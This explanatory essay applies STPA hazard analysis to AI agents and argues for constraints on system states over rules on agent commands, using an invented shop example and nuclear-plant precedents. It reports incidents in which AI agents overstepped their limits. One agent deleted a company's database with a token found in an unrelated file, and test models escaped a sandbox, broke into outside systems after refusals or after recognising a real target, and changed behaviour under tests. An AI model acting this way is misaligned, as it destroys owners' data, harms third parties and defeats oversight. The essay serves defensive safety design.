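# Stating hazard constraints on system states instead of agent actions

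## How hazard analysis treats states and actions

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies, before an accident happens, how a system could cause one and what conditions must hold to prevent it. Engineers developed its methods for equipment such as aircraft and reactors, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses commands and runs them on real computers. The analysis usually produces a list of commands that a controller must not give in certain circumstances. That list is hard to complete for an agent that can type anything into a command line. An engineer can instead write down what must stay true of the data and equipment the agent works on, and block any change that would make it false.

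Both approaches fit inside one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for which Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote the standard handbook. Older techniques such as fault tree analysis look for components or events that fail and estimate how likely each failure is. The handbook's objection is that accidents also happen when nothing has failed. The software of the Mars Polar Lander had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the craft touched down. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, which engineers expected but had left out of the software's requirements, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Something has to keep the system within its constraints, and the analyst asks how that could go wrong, in four steps:

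1. Name the losses, the hazards and the system-level constraints.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and on what information.
3. Find the unsafe control actions.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain why those actions, or the hazards themselves, might occur.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss means losing anything that the people with a stake in the system value and refuse to give up, such as a life, an aircraft, confidential data or a reputation. The handbook defines a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. The state is the set of values that the variables describing the system have at one moment.

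Hazard analysis separates hazards from losses because designers can control only some of the conditions that lead to a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant can keep radioactive material inside the plant, but they cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest town, which also affect whether a release kills anyone. The release is therefore the hazard. Brake failure is not a hazard, because it is a fault in one component and only a possible cause of a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, although every mid-air collision requires it, because aircraft must fly to be useful. Leveson and Thomas suggest limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

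To get a constraint, the analyst inverts the hazard. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes a requirement that aircraft satisfy them, with no mention of a command, pilot or autopilot. The handbook warns against writing a solution into a constraint at this point, since a better solution may turn up. Some system-level constraints instead specify what must happen once a hazard has occurred, for instance that someone must detect a loss of separation and act to prevent a collision. The inverted kind is a state constraint, a condition on the state that must hold at every moment however the state came about. Computer scientists call this an invariant.

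STPA thus begins with states. It has no need of actions until it has a model of who can act.

### The control structure and the process model

A controller, human or machine, issues commands, called control actions, to change a controlled process. Feedback from the process updates the controller's process model, which is its belief about the current state. The controller chooses its next command from that belief, without direct access to the state. An arrow in a diagram of this loop means only that a command can travel that way, and Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply anyone will obey.

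A controller's beliefs about a system can differ from its actual state for ordinary reasons. On some aircraft, an automatic brake controller called the Autobrake slows the plane after landing. While the anti-skid system pulses the brakes, the wheel-speed signal may drop to zero for an instant. The Autobrake may then register the plane as stopped and stay off while it is still rolling down the runway. An AI agent's process model is whatever the language model has taken from its training, its instructions and the output of its earlier commands, any of which may be out of date.

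An AI system can be a controller or part of a controlled process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) places it in the controlled process, under a human controller, and examines how that human could lose control. An agent that administers servers is a controller, and the servers are its controlled process.

### Unsafe control actions

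An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The handbook lists four ways this can happen and illustrates them with the Autobrake.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example from the handbook |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The crew has armed the Autobrake, and it does not brake during the landing roll |
| The controller gives it | The Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
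| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The Autobrake brakes too long after touchdown |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | The Autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft is down to taxi speed |

Each entry has five parts. In the takeoff example, the source is the Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, the context is "during a normal takeoff", and the link is to the hazard of slowing down after V1, the speed by which the crew must have decided whether to abort. The context determines whether the command is unsafe, since the same Brake command is dangerous on takeoff but required on landing. Leveson and Thomas point out that designers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context.

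The analyst then inverts again, turning the entry into the controller constraint that the Autobrake must not give the Brake command during a normal takeoff. This is an action rule, meaning a constraint that names a command or type of command and specifies when the controller may give it.

Leveson and Thomas say the four ways a control action can be unsafe are provably complete. Their claim covers the four categories but not how many unsafe actions belong in each. Barrett and colleagues, who use the method, say that to their knowledge no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a full list of hazards or of the pathways to them.

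Loss scenarios then describe the causes. Many involve a false process model, as in the wheel-speed case, but others involve no unsafe command. For example, a hydraulic valve can fail and apply the brakes during takeoff even though the Autobrake has sent no command. That event violates a constraint on the aircraft's deceleration, and a monitor could detect it, but a rule on the Autobrake's actions would not apply.

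### An agent that maintains a shop

Take an invented case. An online shop employs an AI agent to maintain its servers and its database. The agent has a shell (a command line on the servers), a login to the database, and credentials for the cloud account through which the shop rents its machines and storage. The owners settle on three hazards:

- **H1:** no complete copy of the order records exists.
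- **H2:** cloud spending in a month exceeds $5,000.
- **H3:** a copy of the payment keys exists outside the payment server.

All three hazards are states, and none mentions the agent. H3 shows why a hazard differs from a loss. A stray copy of the keys harms nobody until a thief finds it. The owners control where the keys are, but not thieves.

The next task is to list the unsafe control actions for H1. The agent could delete the orders table while no backup is complete. It could delete the storage volume, the rented disk that holds the database. It could fail to act, letting the backups expire, and then lose the live table to a fault. It could encrypt the backups and discard the key, or close the cloud account with everything in it. Actions can also be unsafe because of their order or duration. The agent could move the database to a new server and wipe the old one before the transfer finishes,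 or stop a backup job halfway and leave a truncated file in place of the last good copy.

Every item on this list is plausible, and one closely resembles a real incident. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. To do this, it used an access token from an unrelated file. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains, and said he had no idea that it could also delete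 volumes. Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. Because the request carried valid authentication, Railway's interface treated it like one from any command-line tool, Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog.

PocketOS did have a kind of action rule. In a reply that Crane published, the agent quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. A model's later account of its conduct is poor evidence of why it acted, but if the agent quoted the instruction correctly, the rule covered only commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent made the deletion through a web request. Railway's safeguard had a similar gap. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, while its programming interface deleted at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface.

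Railway later recovered the data, so a copy must have survived and H1, read strictly, may never have occurred. But for more than 30 hours Crane could not find out whether recovery was possible, and meanwhile some rental firms had no records for customers arriving to collect their cars. An owner who cares about that loss needs to define another hazard for records that exist but that nobody can reach.

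### Why the list does not end

The handbook's procedure assumes that the analyst can name the control actions. The Autobrake has one, Brake, and its parameter is an amount, so the analyst only has to check whether the amount could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction (more on one side than the other). The most important control action of the shop's agent is "run any command", but its parameter is a text of any length, which can itself be a program.

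An agent can delete the orders table, one item on the list above, in several ways. It can drop the table, empty it, overwrite every row with blanks, delete the files that store it, or restore last year's backup over it. It can also put any of these into a script with a harmless name and schedule it to run later. A filter that looks for the database's "drop table" command catches only the first. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) makes the general point that a check run after an agent proposes an action has to anticipate every possible violation, and that the difficulty "grows combinatorially with the complexity of the action space".

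Leveson and Thomas treat it as a mistake to put a command's outcome where its context should be, because that gives the designer nothing to check before the command goes out. Their example of an incorrect entry is "BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision" (the BSCU is the brake system's control unit). An analyst might use almost the same wording to complete the shop's list with one line, "the agent must not run a command that results in no complete copy of the order records." That line is H1 with the word "command" added, and to apply it, someone has to work out what the command would do to the state.

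The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has only a few tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The analysis led to two specifications. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient, and each update must be followed directly by an email to every attendee. The paper then models the tools in Alloy, a language for checking logical models, whose analyzer searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyzer quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were absent, and found none when they were added. This result applies only to a model of the tools, and the component that would intercept real calls had not yet been built.

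Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they considered precise safety requirements hard to state for a general-purpose one. They are probably right if the requirements must cover everything such an agent might do wrong. But the shop's three hazards are easy to state, taking one line each, and the difficulty there lies in the commands.

### Where to put the enforceable constraint

A constraint is enforceable if something other than the agent can check it and refuse a change that breaks it. Doshi and colleagues also want that check to be independent of the agent, so that safety does not hang on the agent following its instructions. For H1 the owners have two forms to choose from:

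- **State constraint:** at every moment, at least one complete copy of the order records exists.
- **Action rule:** the agent must not delete the storage volume while it holds the only complete copy.

Both sentences mention a state, but they differ in what triggers the check. The action rule applies only when the agent gives one named command, so a different command with the same effect passes. The state constraint applies to any change in the copies, whatever sequence of actions led to it. This makes it harder to check. Recognising a request to delete a volume only requires reading the request, while the state constraint requires knowing where all the copies are, whether each is complete, and what the proposed change would do to them.

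The owners can choose the state constraint and keep all of STPA. The system-level constraint from its first step already applies to states, and the permitted actions follow from it. The owners enforce that constraint directly instead of first translating it into rules for each controller, as the usual procedure does. They still need the control structure to find out who else can change the records, and the loss scenarios to find out how a check could rely on false information. The unsafe control actions are also still useful, especially those where a controller fails to act when it should. A check that refuses bad changes would have stopped the call that deleted PocketOS's volume, if it had had information about the volume's contents, but it cannot renew a backup that is about to expire.

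## Deciding which hazards to state as conditions of the system

Forbidding a condition pays off when it stops a route that nobody thought of. It can do that only if four premises hold for the hazard in question:

1. The harm is a condition of the system, and it is the same harm whichever way the system got there.
2. The conditions that matter are far fewer than the routes that lead to them.
3. Something can detect the condition before the loss.
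4. A check stands on every route to the condition.

Whether a check covers every route depends on where the team places the enforcement point, which it can get right or wrong for any hazard. The other premises depend on the hazard itself, so the shop's owners can examine them before they build anything.

### The same harm by every route

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe a hazard at a level where its cause makes no difference, so that the description covers technical faults, design errors and human mistakes alike. One way to test a candidate hazard is to change the cause and see whether the owners still object. H1 passes easily because the shop cannot tell who has paid for what once the last complete copy of the order records is gone, whether a fire, a thief or the agent destroyed it.

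A similar condition, "Every order ever placed has a row in the orders table", fails because the table looks the same whether a row is missing because the agent made a mistake or because a customer asked the shop to erase her data, as the law in many countries entitles her to do. The owners object to the mistake but must comply with the request.

The handbook describes an accident caused by forbidding a condition that only tends to accompany the harm. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When some of these cars crossed on the region's car ferries with their engines off, the device disabled them, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the cars. The company wanted to prevent theft, which depends on who moves a car and whether they have permission, but the device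 could sense only movement and so couldn't distinguish theft from a ferry crossing.

A single incident can also involve two hazards, only one of which is a condition of the system. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database, the missing data were a condition, which a disk fault could also have caused. The agent had also used an access token that it found in an unrelated file. If the owner objects to that even when no harm follows, it is a second hazard, and a constraint on the data will not cover it.

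### Fewer conditions than routes

Suppose the shop's agent had only twenty commands, none with parameters, and ten steps in which to use them. It could still choose among 20¹⁰ sequences, about ten trillion, while the owners have listed three hazards. This comparison makes stating hazards in terms of states look a little better than it is, because states are numerous too. One megabyte of storage can hold 2 to the power of eight million different contents. The owners need a small number of conditions that each cover an enormous number of states, and it is not obvious that a short list of conditions can cover a complicated system.

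The nuclear industry has been trying to do this the longest. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Under most emergency procedures of that period, a crew had to work out which event had occurred and then follow the instructions for it. A crew that misdiagnosed the event would follow the wrong instructions, and there might be no instructions that fit two faults at once.

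After the accident the industry moved towards procedures that start from the plant's physical condition. EDF and AREVA explain the reasoning in their *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the EPR, a reactor they were proposing for Britain. They argue that events and failures can combine in an unlimited number of ways, but that the combinations lead to a limited number of physical states, which a finite list of parameters can describe.

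In a reactor of this type, water in a closed primary circuit carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a secondary circuit turns it into steam for the turbine. A sealed containment building encloses the primary circuit. EDF and AREVA group the parameters into six "state functions" and name the readings that indicate each one.

| State function | Readings |
|---|---|
| Core subcriticality (whether the chain reaction has stopped) | Neutron flux |
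| Water inventory of the primary circuit | Saturation margin at the core outlet (how far the water is from boiling), or water level in the reactor vessel |
| Removal of residual heat from the primary circuit | Primary pressure and core outlet temperature or saturation margin |
| Steam generator integrity | Pressure and radioactivity on the secondary side of each generator |
| Steam generator water inventory | Water level in the generator |
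| Containment integrity | Pressure and radioactivity in the containment |

The condition of these functions determines the crew's strategy. There are six strategies for incidents and eight for accidents when the primary circuit is closed, three more for when it is open, and a separate one for accidents in the fuel pool. If the water inventory has fallen severely, for example, the crew injects as much water as possible while cooling and depressurising the circuit, whether the water was lost because of a broken pipe, a stuck valve or somebody's mistake.

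The crew assesses the functions, acts, and keeps reassessing them for as long as the emergency lasts. EDF and AREVA see this repetition as a way to recover from errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action. An operator who does this is likely to notice an earlier mistake. Even if nobody notices, a mistake that worsens the plant's condition changes the readings, which then indicate a different strategy. On the EPR, a computer performs the diagnosis continuously and sounds a distinct alarm whenever the appropriate strategy changes. The operators can trace its logic on a screen and can make the diagnosis by hand if the computer fails.

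For AI agents, recovery that does not depend on anyone noticing the error is more useful. An agent that reviews its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, whereas a separate program that reads the system's state can work even if the agent does not realise it made a mistake.

EDF tried such instructions on a full-scale simulator before introducing them in its plants. *Design and validation of state based accident control instructions* (1988) reports that they succeeded in about 80 scenarios, more than 60 of which combined several accidents or incidents, together or in succession. EDF was testing its own product, but the tests were well aimed, since procedures written for single events don't cover combined faults. French plants later adopted the approach. *Complementary safety assessments*, from the French nuclear regulator ASNR, describes crews who choose strategies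 by the reactor's physical state, whatever events produced it, and switch to a better procedure if that state worsens.

The precedent supports using a few conditions to cover countless routes to a hazard. It is weaker evidence that a check will work, because these procedures guide a crew after something has gone wrong, while the shop's constraint has to block a change beforehand. The procedures can also fail, and if the core outlet temperature passes 650°C, the crew permanently abandons them for separate guides for a melting core, which prioritize keeping the containment intact and limiting the release.

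### Why some plants kept procedures for particular events

A response chosen without regard to the cause may not fit any one cause closely. EDF and AREVA say that their procedures cover an unlimited set of situations "in a more or less optimised way", depending on how complex the situation is.

*Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes two tracks for handling upsets at Point Lepreau, a Canadian nuclear station. If the crew recognises the cause of an upset and a procedure exists for it, the crew uses that procedure. Otherwise, the crew works from the state of the plant, using a set of critical safety parameters. This second track covers parameters that are heading for their limits as well as those that have passed them.

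The event track probably appeals because it is fast and suited to the specific fault. A crew that knows which pipe has broken can isolate that pipe. But a crew can confidently misdiagnose the cause, as the one at Three Mile Island did, so somebody has to keep watching the parameters while the event procedure runs.

The shop's owners can copy this arrangement. They can keep a few action rules for known mistakes, such as a filter that blocks the database's "drop table" command and returns a message explaining how to archive a table instead. Such a rule takes little effort, and its message is more helpful than a bare refusal. The state constraint covers whatever the filter does not recognise.

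### What physics guarantees and software does not

Six functions are enough for a reactor because it can do harm in only a few ways. The chain reaction can run when it should not, heat can fail to leave the core, or radioactive material can get past its barriers. EDF and AREVA's three fundamental safety objectives correspond to these: control of reactivity, removal of residual heat and containment. Conservation of energy and mass still applies when a crew makes errors in an order that no analyst has imagined.

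No such law limits a server. Order records can be present but encrypted, complete but a year out of date, or intact but out of reach, as PocketOS's were for a while. The agent can also add variables on its own, whereas operators do not usually add state functions to a reactor. If the agent builds a search index to speed up the shop's website, and the index contains customers' addresses, the system now has a variable that did not exist when the owners wrote their constraints.

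So the premise about numbers holds in a weaker form for the shop. A short list of conditions covers every route to the conditions on it, but the owners still have to allow for states missing from the list when they write the constraints.

A list of conditions can be incomplete, just as a list of forbidden commands can, but the harms it misses are ones the owners had not thought of. A command missing from the other list can let the agent cause a harm that they had foreseen and tried to prevent. Owners are also better placed to finish a list of conditions, because it follows from what they refuse to lose, and they know their own business better than they know everything a shell can do. This is an argument from plausibility, since nothing proves that the owners' list is complete, whereas physics comes close to proving it for a reactor.

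### Detecting the condition in time

A condition that meets all the earlier criteria is still useless as a constraint if nothing can detect it. The EPR table shows the level of detail needed, listing an instrument for every function. EDF and AREVA also require designers to ensure that no single wrong reading could make an emergency unacceptably worse. If the computer displays fail, the crew falls back on conventional panels, and if those fail, on a safety system that uses no computers.

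Instruments often measure something close to the condition instead of the condition itself, and the difference can matter. An aircraft's thrust reversers slow it after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so designers program the software to keep them off until the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which the software inferred landing from signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. The runway was very wet, and the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not detect the landing. It kept the reversers off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. "The aircraft is in the air" is an excellent condition on which to base a constraint, but the signs the software relied on were wrong in this case.

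The timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy, and the shop's hazards differ in how late a check can be useful. A useful check on H1 has to run before the change, because once no complete copy of the order records exists, there is nothing to restore from. A check on H3 can still help afterward. If a scan finds a copy of the payment keys in a log file an hour after the agent wrote it there, the owners can delete the file and issue new keys, and they lose something only if a thief used the old keys first.

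### When the wrong is in the act

Some hazards leave the system's data in the same state as a harmless action would. Suppose the agent emails a customer that her parcel shipped yesterday when it is still in the warehouse. The order table is unchanged, and the mail server has sent one more message, just as it would have if the statement were true. The hazard is that the agent made a false statement.

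Entry without permission is similar. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI's security team told the agency responsible that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The team said it had found no evidence that the model deleted data, saw personal information or kept a way back in. Apart from the test file, a constraint that protected the portal's records from loss or alteration would have held throughout. The agency still regarded the incident as a breach, and it would have been one even without the file.

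In principle, a designer can turn an act into a state by adding a variable that records it, such as "the agent has sent a false message", and forbidding the value "yes". But setting the variable requires detecting each false message, which an action rule also requires, so the new constraint gives no more protection against unforeseen routes than the action rule would. Such variables are useful for rules about order and permission, but they do not make a state constraint suitable for a hazard that fails this premise.

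### When the condition is in someone's mind

"No customer believes that her order has shipped when it has not" is a real condition, and violating it is equally bad however the false belief arose. But it can't be used as a constraint because no instrument can measure beliefs. The owners can constrain something close to it, for example that every shipping notice on the mail server has a matching entry in the warehouse's records. That would stop many false notices, but it would miss a misleading phone call or an email that contains only true sentences but omits that the parcel is lost.

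This gap is small for an agent that maintains servers, but it is the main problem for one that sells, negotiates or advises, because most of the harm such an agent could do lies in what other people come to believe.

### When the condition is in another organisation's system

A hazard has to be something the system's designers or operators can control, and they usually cannot control another company's server. Several incidents in 2026 illustrate this for agents with internet access.

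OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking skills. The test ran without the usual safeguards, and the models went looking for the test's answers. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its records of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The agent in the Medicare case had an ordinary task, research into medical spending, but it also lacked the safeguards of a public model.

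| System entered | When | How the entry came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face's own team detected and stopped it, and had begun to contain the damage when OpenAI made contact |
| Three outside organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic found it in July; the two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September |

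In each case the laboratory controlled the agent and another organisation held the state. A constraint such as "no outside system contains an intruder of ours" would not have helped Anthropic, which could not see into those systems, and two of the organisations that could see into them noticed nothing. Notification was also slow. The Australian agency read OpenAI's email a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, nearly three months after the entry. The Australian government has since accepted recommendations that include compulsory reporting of such incidents, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Compulsory reporting informs the owner of the state only after the event.

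Telling the agent to stay out of real systems also proved weak. Anthropic's prompts said the models had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. One continued after recognising that its target was real, another persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, and a third stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that such an instruction can work only if the agent can tell when a system is real.

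A laboratory can look for a condition in its own systems that must fail before the harm can occur. For a test that needs no internet, one such condition is that no path leads from the test machines to the outside. This condition doesn't depend on who opened the path, and engineers can check it before the test begins. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

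OpenAI's case is a harder test of this idea. Its test machines had no direct connection, only a way to install software packages through an intermediary, and the models found an unknown flaw in that intermediary and got out. The condition was the right one, but it became false by a route nobody had listed. A monitor on outgoing connections might have caught the escape, and OpenAI had reason to install one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the company had missed warning signs for weeks. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae reports that he credited the alarm with letting the company warn the state of New South Wales about another improper entry within 48 hours.

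No condition of this type would have covered the Medicare portal. The agent needed the internet for its research, and any sensible list of permitted addresses might have included the portal, which was a public website. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency before it turned to the portal. "Do not look for another way in after a refusal" is a rule about actions and their order, and the owners will need rules like it for agents that work on other people's systems.

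### Choosing the form for the shop's three hazards

The owners can settle the form of most hazards with four questions:

1. **Would they object just as much if someone else, or an accident, had brought the condition about?** If not, the wrong is in the act, and they need an action rule.
2. **Can they write the condition without naming a command?** If not, they are still listing routes.
3. **Is the condition in a system that they control?** If it is in a person's mind or another organisation's system, they should look for a condition on their own side that has to fail first, and write action rules for whatever that leaves open.
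4. **What reading would reveal it, and could they still repair the damage by then?** If they could not, the check has to run before the change.

H1, that no complete copy of the order records exists, works well as a condition of the system because the owners object to it whatever the cause, and its wording names no command. The owners' control over it is less certain, because the copies sit on rented storage, as PocketOS's backups did. They should therefore count only copies whose location and completeness they can check for themselves, and keep at least one that the agent's provider account cannot reach. Since nothing can repair the loss of the last copy, they have to check before a loss occurs.

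H2, monthly cloud spending above $5,000, passes the first two questions because a dollar spent on a forgotten test machine counts the same as any other. The reading comes from the billing system of another organisation, the cloud provider, which makes it available to customers. It may arrive hours late, but overspending grows gradually, so the delay adds a limited amount to the bill, and the owners can allow for it by acting well before the limit. They can raise the limit if they want to spend more in December.

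H3, a copy of the payment keys outside the payment server, needs to be split. The state form works as it stands for the shop's own machines, because the owners can search them for copies. But "outside the payment server" also covers every other computer, which nobody can search. The agent itself may send the keys to one of those computers. If the shop does not run the language model on its own hardware, any file the agent opens goes to the company that runs it, so the agent creates a forbidden copy just by reading the key file.

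The owners can instead require that no credential the agent can reach gives permission to read the keys. They can check this at any time, and it covers copying by email, by script or by the agent's own reading. The requirement has to include credentials nobody meant the agent to have, like the token it found at PocketOS. If a copy gets out anyway, the owners can replace the keys, which makes the old ones useless.

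## Writing the constraints

The shop's owners have chosen the form of their constraints, but "no complete copy of the order records exists" is still a sentence for people. A program that checks it every few minutes needs to know what counts as a copy and when a copy is complete. The owners can get from the hazard to a condition that the program can check in five steps:

1. Draw the boundary of the system.
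2. Name the variables on which the hazard depends.
3. Write a condition on those variables that a program can evaluate.
4. Link the condition to its hazard.
5. Name the people who may change its terms.

### The boundary and the variables

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction conceived by the analyst, and they advise drawing its boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. The shop's boundary includes the servers, the database, the cloud account, the backup storage and every credential that gives access to any of them. The cloud provider owns the servers, but they belong inside the boundary because the shop's owners can inspect and change what runs on them. Customers and the company that runs the language model are outside it.

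Mistakes at this step are usually omissions. A developer may keep a copy of the database on a laptop, or a former contractor may have opened a second cloud account in the shop's name. No check will cover either one unless the owners include it in the boundary.

Choosing the variables takes more thought. In H1, "complete" is hard to define because a copy can only be complete relative to something. Suppose the owners call a backup complete when it matches the live orders table. If the agent empties the table by mistake, the next nightly backup will be empty too. The check will pass because the two match, and it will keep passing after the older backups expire and the shop has no order records left.

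The owners need a reference that the agent cannot change, such as a ledger of order numbers that allows additions but not deletions. The checkout page can add each new order number through an account the agent cannot use. When a customer asks the shop to erase her data, the shop blanks her name and address but keeps the order number, so that obeying the law does not make the records incomplete.

The variables for H1 are then where each copy is, which order numbers it contains, whether anyone has restored it, and which credentials can alter it. H2 depends on the charges so far this month and the charges the shop has already committed to. H3 depends on where the payment keys are and what each credential within the agent's reach permits. The owners should take the permissions from the provider's records. Crane knew why he had created the PocketOS token, but he couldn't tell from its purpose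 that it could delete volumes.

### Turning H1 to H3 into C1 to C3

Leveson and Thomas warn against using the word "unsafe" to define a hazard. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" does not specify which flights count as unsafe. The shop's equivalent is "the payment keys must stay safe", which no program can evaluate.

| Constraint | Bad wording | Good wording |
|---|---|---|
| C1, from H1 | A backup of the database must exist. | At every moment, at least one copy of the order records lies in storage that no credential within the agent's reach can alter, contains every order number that entered the ledger more than 24 hours ago, and has passed a restore test. |
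| C2, from H2 | No agent may spend more than $50. | This month's charges on all the shop's cloud accounts, plus the charges already committed for the rest of the month, never exceed $5,000. |
| C3, from H3 | The payment keys must stay safe. | No key that can authorise payments or refunds for the shop exists on any of its machines except the payment server, and no credential within the agent's reach gives permission to read or create such a key. |

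An empty file called "backup" satisfies the bad wording of C1. The good wording still allows the backup to be up to 24 hours old, so the shop could lose up to a day's orders if the live database vanished. This makes C1 slightly weaker than the exact opposite of H1. Copying each order as it arrives would close the gap but cost more. The owners may reasonably decline to pay for that, but they should write the gap down instead of letting the word "complete" hide it.

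C2 counts commitments because an agent can reserve a machine today and leave the charge for later in the month.

C3 describes keys by what they can do, while H3 covers only "a copy of the payment keys", meaning the keys that exist now. Many payment companies let an account holder issue more keys with the same powers, and H3 would miss a new key on the web server because it isn't a copy of an existing one. Writing the constraint has therefore exposed a fault in H3, which the owners should correct. Leveson and Thomas expect this and tell analysts to revise the hazards as later steps turn up new ones.

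The owners also have to decide what should happen while a constraint is violated. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own code. They write their constraints in sets of three, one of which begins by requiring that the AI system have only the permissions its current task needs. If it has more, the company must detect the excess and revoke it before the system uses it. If the system has used the excess permissions and caused a loss, the company must undo the changes, including any accounts or credentials the system created. The shop's owners already plan to replace any payment key that turns up in the wrong place, and they can complete C3 by adding that they will trace and refund the payments if a thief has used the key.

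### Scope

The bad wording of C2 sets a figure that a program can check, but it limits each agent's spending instead of the total. Suppose the maintenance agent starts helper agents, as many such systems can, and each has a $50 limit. With 200 helpers, the shop can spend $10,000 in a month, twice what H2 allows, without any agent breaking its limit. The owners could cut the limit to $25, but then no agent could do a legitimate $40 job, and 201 helpers could still exceed the budget.

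The constraint limits the wrong variable, because it applies to one agent's share while the hazard concerns the total on the shop's accounts. The same error can occur with time, since a limit of $50 a day permits $1,500 over a 30-day month, or with accounts, if the limit covers one cloud account and the agent can open another. The owners can catch these errors by asking whether the hazard could occur even if every instance of the constraint holds. Limits per agent are still worth having in addition to a limit on the total because they stop a runaway helper early and show which one it is.

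Carlucci and colleagues describe a non-financial version of this error. In the company they model, reviewers examine each code change separately, and nobody assesses the combined effect of the changes on security. Similarly, exceptions to a rule can each be sensible but together make the rule largely ineffective.

### The link to the hazard and the authority to change it

Leveson and Thomas write the hazard's label in brackets after each constraint to link the two. A constraint can address several hazards, and a hazard may need several constraints. The links matter most when a constraint blocks something a person wants to do. An engineer who wants to free disk space, and finds that C1 blocks her, can look up H1 and see what she would be risking. If the shop later hands all its payments to an outside company and keeps no keys, the link also shows that C3 is no longer needed.

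Someone must have the authority to make such changes, but published accounts of AI companies tend to leave out who does. Carlucci and colleagues built their model from the companies' safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, and from legislation. These documents describe controls such as access rules, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (restricted environments in which an agent runs), but they don't identify who writes the policies those controls enforce. They name one authority who can expand a model's deployment, but none who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that the companies may have such people without naming them in public documents.

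The shop's owners can name a person for each constraint who may tighten or loosen it. That authority should also cover the definitions the constraints use: the list of cloud accounts in C2, the ledger in C1 and the program that runs the restore test. Checking spending against a limit can't show that someone has raised the limit from $5,000 to $8,000, so that needs a separate rule about changes to the limit.

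### A condition that no instrument can read

A constraint can describe a state rather than a command and still be impossible for a program to check. Carlucci and colleagues list the hazard that a company's safeguards do not fit the model it has deployed. Inverted, this becomes a requirement that safeguards and oversight "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level of the deployed AI model". A program can't check this because tests only sample a model's capabilities, and there is no common unit for comparing safeguards with capabilities. The same study lists another hazard, that agents work faster than the company can detect a problem and intervene. This one is easier to turn into a check because both sides of the comparison can be measured in time.

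A company could replace the constraint on safeguards with a measurable one. For instance, no version of a model may have write access to the company's code unless testers have tried at least 200 times in the last 30 days to get that version past the current safeguards and failed every time. A program can check this from a version number, a date and a list of results. The constraint is also violated as soon as someone installs a new model, which addresses Carlucci and colleagues' worry that one can arrive overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old one.

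The measurable substitute misses whatever the testers did not think to try. It can stay true for weeks after someone discovers that the model has a new ability. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work, which is doubtful. Lim and Neo (2026) designed the method in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* partly because capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and adjust to them. The company should therefore keep the unmeasurable sentence beside the measurable one, so that someone can check from time to time whether the measurable one still serves its purpose.

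### Whether the list of bad states ever ends

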